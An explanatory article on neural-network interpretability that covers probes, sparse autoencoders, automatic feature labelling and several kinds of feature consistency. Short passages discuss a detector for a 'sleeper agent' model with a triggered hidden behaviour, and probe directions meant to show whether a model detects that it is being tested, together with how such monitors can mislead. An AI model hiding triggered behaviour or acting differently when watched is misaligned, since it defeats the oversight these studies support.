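# Consistency of an internal feature across inputs as a criterion for trusting explanations

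## What a feature is, and five things "consistent" can mean

In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, a feature is a quantity inside a model that researchers can measure on any input and that seems to track something recognisable, such as a language, a bridge, a false statement or a request for help with a crime. Researchers explain a language model by finding and naming its features. People then rely on some of these names in practice. For example, a safety monitor may read one feature while a model is running and raise a flag whenever its value is high, on the assumption that the feature stands for "deception" or "harmful request".

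Whether a feature's name is right is an empirical question. The usual evidence is consistency, meaning that the feature responds to the same thing on many different inputs. But "consistency" can refer to at least five separate properties, and a feature can have some of them without the others.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list is 2,304 numbers long, according to the set-up in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The list is a vector, h, in a 2,304-dimensional space.

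The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, which is one of the model's internal numbers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because models encode more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far h points in that direction.

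A linear probe gets its weights from labelled examples. Researchers collect activations h on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the first group and low for the second. On a new text, a score above some threshold counts as a detection. High accuracy shows that the concept can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this caution to the whole method.

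Probes and other detectors are usually scored by AUROC. If texts are drawn at random in pairs, one with the concept and one without, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the text with the concept the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a detector on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector was simply the average activation on prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes, minus the average on the same prompts with the answer no. The resulting direction picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

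### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The dictionary items are its features. Unlike a probe, an SAE does not need someone to choose the concept beforehand.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and store h at one chosen layer. The SAE's encoder then computes how strongly each feature is on:

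z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Every row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, so the multiplication gives one score per feature, and b_enc shifts the scores. The function σ sets most of them to zero. In the standard version it removes negative scores; in a "top-k" SAE only the k highest scores survive, with k often somewhere between 32 and 150. What is left, z, is the list of feature activations, and a feature "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations:

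ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. If only two features are on, at strengths 5 and 2, then ĥ is 5 times the first feature's column plus 2 times the second's, plus the constant b_dec.

Training adjusts both matrices to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the sum penalises switching features on, and λ sets how heavily the second penalty counts relative to the first. Top-k SAEs omit the second penalty because k already limits how many features can be on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were on for an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

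This objective does not refer to meaning. It selects features that help reconstruct activations sparsely, so whether a feature matches a concept has to be checked afterwards. Papers differ on how much the word "feature" should imply. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that predicts a concept and causally matters to its expression. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a candidate unit of analysis, with no guarantees. The looser usage is safer when the link to the concept is itself in question.

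### How a feature gets its label

SAE features come without descriptions, and there are millions of them, too many to describe by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the standard automatic procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description of what the snippets had in common. Another model then received the description and a set of new snippets, and had to identify which ones activated the feature. Describing a million features this way cost about $200.

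A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets are used to write it. Many labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most. Templeton and colleagues, for example, introduced their features with passages from the top 20. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples are concise and describe those examples well, but fit weaker activations poorly. Labels from the whole range of activation strengths cover more but are sometimes too vague to be informative. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which labels reflected top examples from one or a few languages and missed weaker ones. It has since become common to sample both top and weaker examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero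 activations.

Sampling more widely among a feature's firings doesn't fix a deeper limitation: the sample still excludes inputs on which the feature stayed silent. Suppose a feature fires on some requests for weapons instructions and stays silent on others. The labelling model sees snippets only from the requests on which it fired, so it writes "requests for weapons instructions", just as it would if the feature fired on all of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) makes this point with a feature for harmful requests, whose activating examples don't show what it fails to do. Quality control can have the same limitation. A filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) grades "activation consistency" from 1 to 5 by comparing marked passages with one another, all of which come from texts on which the feature fired.

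One remedy is to generate new texts that fit the label and check whether the feature activates on them. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature had a published label about web development instructions, but it did not activate on texts that a model wrote to fit that label. It responded to a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels were plausible descriptions of the text on which the features fired.

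### Changing a feature

The methods so far only read the model, but researchers can also intervene on it. Ablation removes a feature with direction w by subtracting from h the part that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and the model then continues from there. Steering adds a direction v at a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. If an intervention changes the output in a way that fits the feature's label, that is evidence that the feature affects the model's behavior as well as correlating with something in the text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

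### Five kinds of consistency

**Specificity** is the share of a feature's firings on which the labelled concept is present, which statisticians call precision. False alarms lower it, as when a "harmful request" feature also fires on crime reporting. Templeton and colleagues measured it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 firings per feature against the label. Strong firings matched the label very well, but weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A specificity figure therefore means little unless it states how strong a firing had to be to count.

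**Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of a concept's instances on which the feature fires. Failures here are harder to notice because the feature doesn't fire. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias. They settled for checking that the bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Huang and colleagues don't use a label for the concept. They paraphrase texts on which a feature fires and compute the probability that it still fires. They acknowledge that this measure can mislead, since a feature that tracks a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes.

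A bad score on either measure can result from a bad label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had the label "belt". Judged against that label, the feature misses every leather belt, but with a better label those would no longer count as misses. The terms can also confuse readers, because some papers grade the label instead of the feature, which swaps precision and recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", with an explanation that covers every "stop". The explanation has good recall and poor precision, which means the feature has high specificity and low sensitivity.

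**Uniformity** means that one rule for reading the feature, including its sign and threshold, holds in every domain and context. Take a direction that is high for true statements about geography and low for true statements about arithmetic. Its AUROC is 1 on geography and 0 on arithmetic, so anyone who knows the domain can read it perfectly, but the sign of the rule changes between domains. Puri and colleagues score features by |2 × AUROC − 1|, which hides this change. Their measure counts neurons that encode a concept by going negative, so this direction scores 1 in both domains. A shifting threshold is even harder to spot. If every score in one domain is ten points higher than in another, the AUROC can still be 1 within each domain, even though no single cut-off works for both.

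**Effect consistency** means that intervening on the feature changes the model's output in the same way on different inputs. It fails when steering towards "refusal" makes a model decline one request and comply more readily with another. For paraphrases of one input, Barez and colleagues propose the score 1 − (variance of the effect) / (mean squared effect). If ablating the feature lowers the probability of an answer by 0.4 on every paraphrase, the score is 1. If it lowers the probability by 0.4 on half of them and raises it by 0.4 on the other half, the score is 0, even though the feature had a sizeable effect every time.

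**Run-to-run stability** is how often a similar feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. They usually test this by pairing the two SAEs' features according to how similar their directions are, then measuring how close each pair is. A feature fails the test when the new SAE has no feature with a similar direction. Both runs use the same model, so any difference comes from the SAE's training.

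### One feature on a thousand texts

Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful request", and researchers test it on 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful by a standard that doesn't depend on the feature.

| | Fires | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The feature fires on 80 texts, 60 of them harmful, so its specificity is 60/80, or 75%. It fires on 60 of the 100 harmful texts, so its sensitivity is 60%. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of harmless cases that are not flagged, which here would be 880/900, or about 98%. If the feature fires more strongly on all 60 harmful texts than on any of the 20 harmless ones, its AUROC is about 0.80, with silent texts counted as tied with each other.

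Someone writing a label would rank the 80 firings by strength and look at the top 20. On the same assumption, all 20 are harmful requests, so the label seems obvious, but the feature could produce that list with any sensitivity from 20%, if it fires on no other harmful texts, up to 100%. The 40 misses might have something in common, such as being in Spanish or being written as stories, and the list would look the same.

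Adding inactive texts may not reveal a feature's misses when harmful requests are rare. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes inactive texts when it generates labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 random inactive examples, plus up to 50 harder ones on which a feature with a similar direction fires. In the thousand texts above, a random draw of 50 from the 920 inactive ones would include about two misses on average. But one in ten of those texts is harmful, a much higher share than in ordinary text. If harmful requests made up one text in 10,000, a feature with the same 60% sensitivity would miss a harmful request in one text in 25,000, and 50 random inactive texts would have about a 0.2% chance of including any misses. Finding the misses requires a collection of harmful requests that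 someone has assembled without using the feature.

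## Why consistency counts as evidence, and what it cannot prove

A feature that fires on harmful requests in English, in Spanish and inside stories seems a better candidate for the label "harmful request" than one that fires only on the English ones. This intuition depends on what a concept is, which Barez and colleagues define as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays identifiable across instances and contexts. Their example is the word "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river. When the sentence makes clear that it means a lender, the concept "financial institution" is the same in a news report as in a loan agreement. A feature that represents this concept should therefore have high activation in both texts and low activation where "bank" means a riverbank.

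Barez and colleagues also describe a hypothetical neuron that would be easy to interpret. Its value would be large wherever the word "blue" appears and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. This ideal neuron would be sensitive and specific, and its effect would be consistent.

The definition supports less than it seems to, though. Barez and colleagues say that identifiability concerns a concept's meaning, not the process that recognises it, so a model could contain several recognisers for one concept. They also allow for concepts that have no natural human description, so a feature that looks erratic under every English label might still consistently track one of these concepts.

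Consistency is also evidence that a feature's match with a property is not a coincidence. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a correlation between an internal state and a property must hold for a single reason, which rules out coincidences. We can recognise such a correlation by whether it generalises. If a feature matched a property on fifty inputs by chance, there would be no reason to expect it to match on the fifty-first.

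Each match is stronger evidence for a label when rival labels make that match less likely. Suppose the expected reading would appear on 90% of new inputs if the label were correct, and on 45% if a rival label were correct. Each expected reading then doubles the odds in favour of the label over its rival, and ten of them multiply the odds by about a thousand, provided that the inputs are independent. If the expected reading would also appear on 90% of inputs under the rival label, no number of these readings changes the odds.

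### Four requirements for a belief, three for a representation

Philosophers who work on language models treat consistency as one requirement among several. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They consider states that come with a decoder, such as a direction and a probe that reads truth from it.

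**Accuracy** means the decoder gives the right answer on most statements about which the model should have true beliefs. People attribute beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

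**Coherence** means that the readings fit together. If a decoder reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should read the negation as false, and it should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading. Theories of rational belief and good measurement both require coherence, without which nobody could say what the model believes.

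**Uniformity**, as defined earlier and applied here to truth, means that one representation and one way of decoding it work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because people most want to read a model's beliefs when they don't know the answer themselves, so they have to rely on a decoder they checked on other subjects.

**Use** means that the representation guides the text the model produces, as one would expect a belief to guide action. In one illustration, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If experimenters push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is hard to apply in general, because honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs but act on them differently.

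Harding asks, more modestly, when a pattern of activations represents some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The first of Harding's three criteria is *information*, which means that a probe trained on the activations should predict the property on inputs it hasn't seen. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recover linguistic properties even when the model can't use them for its task.

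Harding therefore also requires *use*, meaning that erasing only this information should damage the output in the way the property predicts. After "the man with the children", a model without information about number should sometimes continue with "is" and sometimes with "are". If it switched to "was" instead, the experimenters would have disturbed something other than number.

The last criterion, *misrepresentation*, requires that the activations can be wrong about an input. Harding wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. If BERT, a language model from 2018, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

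Herrmann and Levinstein regard this last criterion as redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. They also point out that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. Uniformity is therefore a standard for belief, and extending it to every feature requires further argument.

### Uniformity as a matter of degree

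Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it concerns how useful a representation is to people. Uniformity can range from a single direction at one layer representing truth for every sentence to no direction working consistently even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to fall in between. As weak evidence against strong uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding of different truth directions for closely related classes of statement.

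Whether a feature counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for truth work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. If someone used this pattern as a rule for choosing which layer to probe, Herrmann and Levinstein would call the result highly uniform, even though the readings came from different layers.

This flexibility needs a limit, because otherwise a list that gives a separate direction for each subject could also count as a "rule". People can use a rule about layers to decide where to look in a subject they haven't studied yet, which they can't do with a list compiled by checking known answers subject by subject.

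Herrmann and Levinstein are more hesitant about stability over time. A model's weights change during training, and it isn't clear which beliefs ought to survive those changes. During a conversation the weights stay fixed, but the prompt supplies new information, so some readings ought to change. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that new information should not generally change some of a model's beliefs, but they leave open whether to require this. A different reading later in a conversation therefore counts against a feature only if nothing in the conversation justified the change.

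### Other properties that fit the same inputs

A feature could be consistent on every input that anyone can test and still have the wrong label. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this is a serious risk for truth. A test of accuracy needs statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. A feature would also pass this test if it tracked whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, true and believed by most Westerners, or accepted by scientists, because these properties go together with truth on such statements. More test sentences don't help if they are also settled facts.

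Coherence doesn't rule out the rivals either. "True in some other possible world" is as logically consistent as "true". A feature for "true and easy to verify online" works on claims that anyone could look up, but it may fail on claims that nobody can check, where a truth detector is most valuable and mistaking this feature for truth would matter most.

Common misconceptions do not reliably show whether a feature represents truth or popular opinion. If a feature is high for "bulls hate the colour red", it may represent popular opinion, or it may represent truth in a model that shares the misconception. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy test normally avoids such sentences because it calls for statements that the model very probably has right.

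Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a toy translator that shows how a surface property can be mistaken for a concept. It sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It translates "kitten" as the French *chaton*, and does the same with the unfamiliar word "kitty", which shares "ki", "it" and "tt". Someone who tested only words for cats might conclude that the translator has a category for young cats. But the same rule would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*. Testing that one word would reveal that the translator relies on spelling, which any number of further cat words might not reveal.

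Something similar happens with real models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that supposedly show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Like the sleeper-agent detector, each direction is the difference between two averages, one over prompts that announce an evaluation and one over prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings for each type of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and used every pair to frame the same tasks.

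Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Someone who used only one pair and varied the tasks would have seen almost perfect consistency, most of it due to the shared wording.

The test set's "evaluation" examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its "ordinary use" examples were real requests from users, so a detector of question format would score well. Noël constructed directions that carried no information about evaluation, and they still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. High scores on this test set are therefore poor evidence that models represent being tested. These results don't show that models lack such a representation, and Noël doesn't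 claim otherwise.

Interventions can rule out rival properties that play no part in the model's answers. But a model that answered according to popular opinion would also change its answers if experimenters reversed a popular-opinion feature. In Harding's version of the test, experimenters hold other properties fixed while they change the one of interest. In practice they can do this only for properties that someone has thought of.

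A better design is to specify the rival explanations in advance. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) takes this approach in a study of 25 models. Its hypothesis is that if a model encodes grammaticality, a probe for it should transfer from one grammatical phenomenon to another, but not to other sentence properties that merely correlate with grammaticality. Ordinary consistency tests check only the first of these predictions.

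Harding notes that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that nobody can alter the information about one without altering the other. In that case, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent, so a label that picks one may be only a convention.

### A description that always fits

Every feature responds with perfect consistency to whatever makes it fire. In the earlier example, the "harmful request" feature fired on 80 of a thousand texts. A list of those 80 texts describes the feature with 100% specificity and sensitivity on the thousand texts, better than "harmful request" on both counts, but it doesn't predict whether the feature will fire on the next text. Yetman makes the same point about explanation in general, noting that "what happens, happens" is a maximally unified account of everything but conveys no information.

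The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem remains even when the description makes real predictions. He called a thing "grue" if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for emeralds first observed after that date.

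Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial either-or depends on the starting vocabulary. If "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", are the basic words, then "green" becomes the either-or: grue if someone observes it before the date, bleen otherwise. This is a practical difficulty with language models, because a model's basic features may not line up with English words. Describing a single direction in activation space might take a long list of alternatives in English. An awkward label is therefore a reason to suspect that a feature is a jumble, but not proof.

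A closely related puzzle in the philosophy of mind is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs cause a certain mental state, and foxes in poor light sometimes cause it too. The state could mean "dog", with the foxes causing errors, or it could mean "dog or fox" and never have been in error. A theory based only on what triggers the state needs some further principle to choose between these interpretations.

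A false alarm raises the same choice for a feature. Someone can keep the label "harmful request" and count crime reporting as an error, or widen the label to "harmful request or crime reporting" and record no errors. Harding's misrepresentation criterion rules out widening the label this way because it compares the activations with the input's true label, which does not come from the activations.

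Yetman denies that something must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. A map of Toronto might show the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, and a driver who kept to the highways would do as well with it as with an accurate map. A map can therefore be wrong without causing its user to fail. But only someone who knows the streets independently of the map can tell where it is wrong. Testing a feature's label also requires an independent standard, whether or not Yetman is right about representation.

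So whoever tests the label has to choose the inputs without looking at the feature's values on them, as in the search for misses in the thousand texts. The label itself may still be based on the feature's past firings.

A revised label also needs testing on new inputs, because the inputs that prompted the revision can't confirm it. If a feature misses some harmful requests, a researcher might narrow its label from "harmful request" to "harmful request in English", and then to "harmful request in English outside fiction". Each change may be correct, just as "under someone's belt" was a better label than "belt". But without new tests after each revision, the label gets closer to a list of the texts on which the feature fired.

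### Tracking a concept in pieces

A feature can also fail a consistency test even when the model tracks the concept well. For example, a test set might contain 200 true statements, half about cities and half about arithmetic, and 200 false ones. One feature fires on exactly the true statements about cities, and another fires on exactly the true statements about arithmetic. As a detector of true statements, each has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 50%, although the two together detect every true statement.

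Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues more generally against assuming that a network has only one kind of internal vehicle for what it represents, or only one format. If that is right, a low consistency score shows that a particular feature doesn't cover the concept, but the model may still have the concept.

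Defenders of uniformity can ask why these count as two pieces of one concept. Perhaps the model has separate concepts of truth about cities and truth about arithmetic, and only the human observer groups them together. Yetman gives a reason to take this seriously. We say that a squirrel represents the location of a bird feeder because this gives one explanation of how it gets there under many different conditions. An account based on its basic physical or neural activity would need a different explanation for each set of conditions. An explanation that lists a new feature for every subject has the same defect.

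The best way to answer this challenge is to look at how the rest of the model uses the two features. If reversing either one changes the model's answer to "is this true?", and both affect whether it repeats or corrects a user's claim, then the model uses them as the same kind of information. If they affect unrelated behaviour, probably only the observer's description unites them. So a consistent effect can support the claim that a model has a concept, even when no single reading of that concept holds across all inputs.

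Yetman's position fits this answer. In a comment on Herrmann and Levinstein, Yetman suggests that uniformity may be a fair condition on belief but not on representation in general. Yetman also objects to Harding's practice of tying each representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This standard requires a representation to support a wide range of behaviour, but leaves open how many internal parts support that behaviour.

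That may be enough to say that a model has a concept, but it is less useful to someone who has to read the concept from the model's activations. A person who knows the city feature and the arithmetic feature still doesn't know which feature to read when the model makes a claim about medicine. To find out, they would need medical claims whose truth they already knew.

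## When one feature responds to several concepts

One feature can also respond to several concepts. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists an SAE feature that is active on sentences about the football club Ajax, the warship HMS Ajax and the Ajax of Greek myth. These subjects share a name, so a better label, "the name Ajax", could solve the problem, as with the "belt" feature. But many polysemantic features respond to things with nothing obvious in common.

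### Storing more concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. If the model stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. A reading of one concept then picks up traces of others, which is called interference.

Suppose a model represents five concepts in two dimensions. The most even arrangement is five directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart and numbered in order around the circle. The reading for concept 1 measures how far the activations point along direction 1. If only concept 2 is on, at strength 1, this reading is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature for concept 1 stays off in this case, but it wrongly fires if concept 2 is on at strength 2, because the reading is then 0.62. The same happens if both neighbours, concepts 2 and 5,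 are on at strength 1.

Comparing the readings along the five concepts' directions works better than looking for a different single direction. When only one concept is on, its own direction always gives the highest reading, however strong the concept is. A different direction wouldn't solve the problem, because a concept affects the reading along any direction that isn't at right angles to it, and no direction in the plane is at right angles to more than one of these five.

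A model can therefore tolerate interference if few of its concepts are on at once. Extra dimensions also reduce interference. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, positive or negative. If 100 other concepts are on at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically total about 0.2. Real directions aren't random, and those of related concepts may lie much closer together. Still, the calculation may help explain why strong firings matched their labels better than weak ones in the work by Templeton and colleagues.

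Neurons can be polysemantic even when a model has enough dimensions for its concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions rotation as another cause. For example, two concepts might have directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to both of a model's two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although a pair of probes could separate them perfectly. Not every neuron in a layer is polysemantic, however. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a network may reserve some neurons for its most important or frequent features and compress the other features into superposition.

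Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, propose an alternative to the superposition account. They treat a neuron as a combination of several categories from neurons in the previous layer, with a more homogeneous zone where the categories intersect. On this view, a neuron's meaning could be clear in one part of its range and muddled elsewhere.

### Different meanings at different strengths

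A neuron's strongest activations can leave out much of what it responds to, as work on image models has shown. Mu and Andreas labelled neurons using the top 0.5% of their activations and judged 31% of the neurons polysemantic. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts that best matched the active parts of the images. They inspected 128 random neurons by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic when they considered all five ranges. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range.

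These two percentages aren't directly comparable. A neuron passed the later test only if its labels in all five ranges were related, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that this judgement is subjective. The lowest range often had no specific meaning, since in 93% of cases its label was of a kind the method also produced for untrained networks, such as a list of colours.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested whether ranges of a neuron's activation could separate concepts in language models. They used BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, with texts already labelled by topic, emotion or sentiment. For each neuron and concept, they collected the neuron's activations on all texts with that concept. These values roughly followed a bell curve. They then assigned the concept a range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean activation, which covers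 almost 99% of a bell curve.

In one Llama neuron, texts with activations near the middle of the science and technology range were about microprocessors. Texts near the upper edge leaned towards business, and those near the lower edge leaned towards sport and world news. A single threshold would not work for this neuron, because the clearest technology texts lie between two cut-offs.

The overlap between concepts varies widely in Haider and colleagues' measurements, though they describe it as limited. In BERT, 86% of the overlaps between pairs of DBpedia categories (types of encyclopedia entry) were below 25%. In Llama, only 4% of the overlaps between pairs of emotions were below 25%, and 76% were above 50%. Their plots show less overlap among the neurons most active for a concept than among the others.

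They then tried to remove one concept from a model while preserving the others. They selected 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. One method set these neurons to zero on every input, and the other set a neuron to zero only when its value fell in the target concept's range. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target concept, whole neurons | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, range only |
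|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges did less damage to the other concepts in every row and removed the target almost as well. In Llama, though, the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points. This can happen because the concepts' ranges overlap. If two concepts have bell curves of equal width and their means are two standard deviations apart, a range that covers nearly all of one also covers about 69% of the other. Ranges contain information about which concept is present, but often not enough to identify it from a single neuron.

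### One neuron, four datasets

Activation strength can't resolve the ambiguity if two concepts activate a feature equally strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this problem when they labelled neurons by the sentences that activated them most. On Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. On sentences from novels, it was most active when characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear and consistent label.

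To see how often a neuron responds to several concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or randomly chosen ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

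The result for random directions undermines the usual way of labelling features. If clear patterns appear just as often for random directions as for neurons, finding one is almost no evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the arrangement of BERT's activations, in which similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a new dataset brings a new group of neighbours. The patterns also depended on the annotators, some of whom found them far more readily than others.

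Differences in activation strength explain only part of the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences between pairs of datasets, and the ranges overlapped in 38% of comparisons. In those cases, strength alone couldn't fully separate the two groups of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable relation to particular words. In 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation within a single dataset. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. By chance, it would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in one dataset and far fewer in all four, so a few of these relations are probably general. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

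Later researchers have mostly taken the paper as a warning about labels that come from dataset examples. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites it as a case where neurons seemed to encode one concept within each dataset but encoded unrelated concepts across datasets. That reading leaves out the random directions, which suggest that some of the patterns came from the datasets rather than the neurons, so a count of 2.5 patterns per neuron may overstate how many meanings a neuron has.

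### Several labels for one feature

A feature with several meanings could be given several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) automates this. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and uses another model to turn each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups, and a language model describes the 20 most active excerpts in each. The more similar the five descriptions are, the less polysemantic the feature appears to be. For a neuron that responds to units of time, for example, almost all the descriptions mentioned time.

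One neuron in GPT-2 XL had earlier been labeled possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and words such as "a" and "an".

Like any revised label, these descriptions need testing on new text. Kopf and colleagues had a model write texts to match each description, then measured how well the feature's activation separated those texts from ordinary text. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives one description.

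But choosing the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons other neurons' descriptions, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average over all five correct descriptions was also 0.65, close to the older method's score. PRISM therefore found at least one good description for many neurons, but its typical description was no better than a single label.

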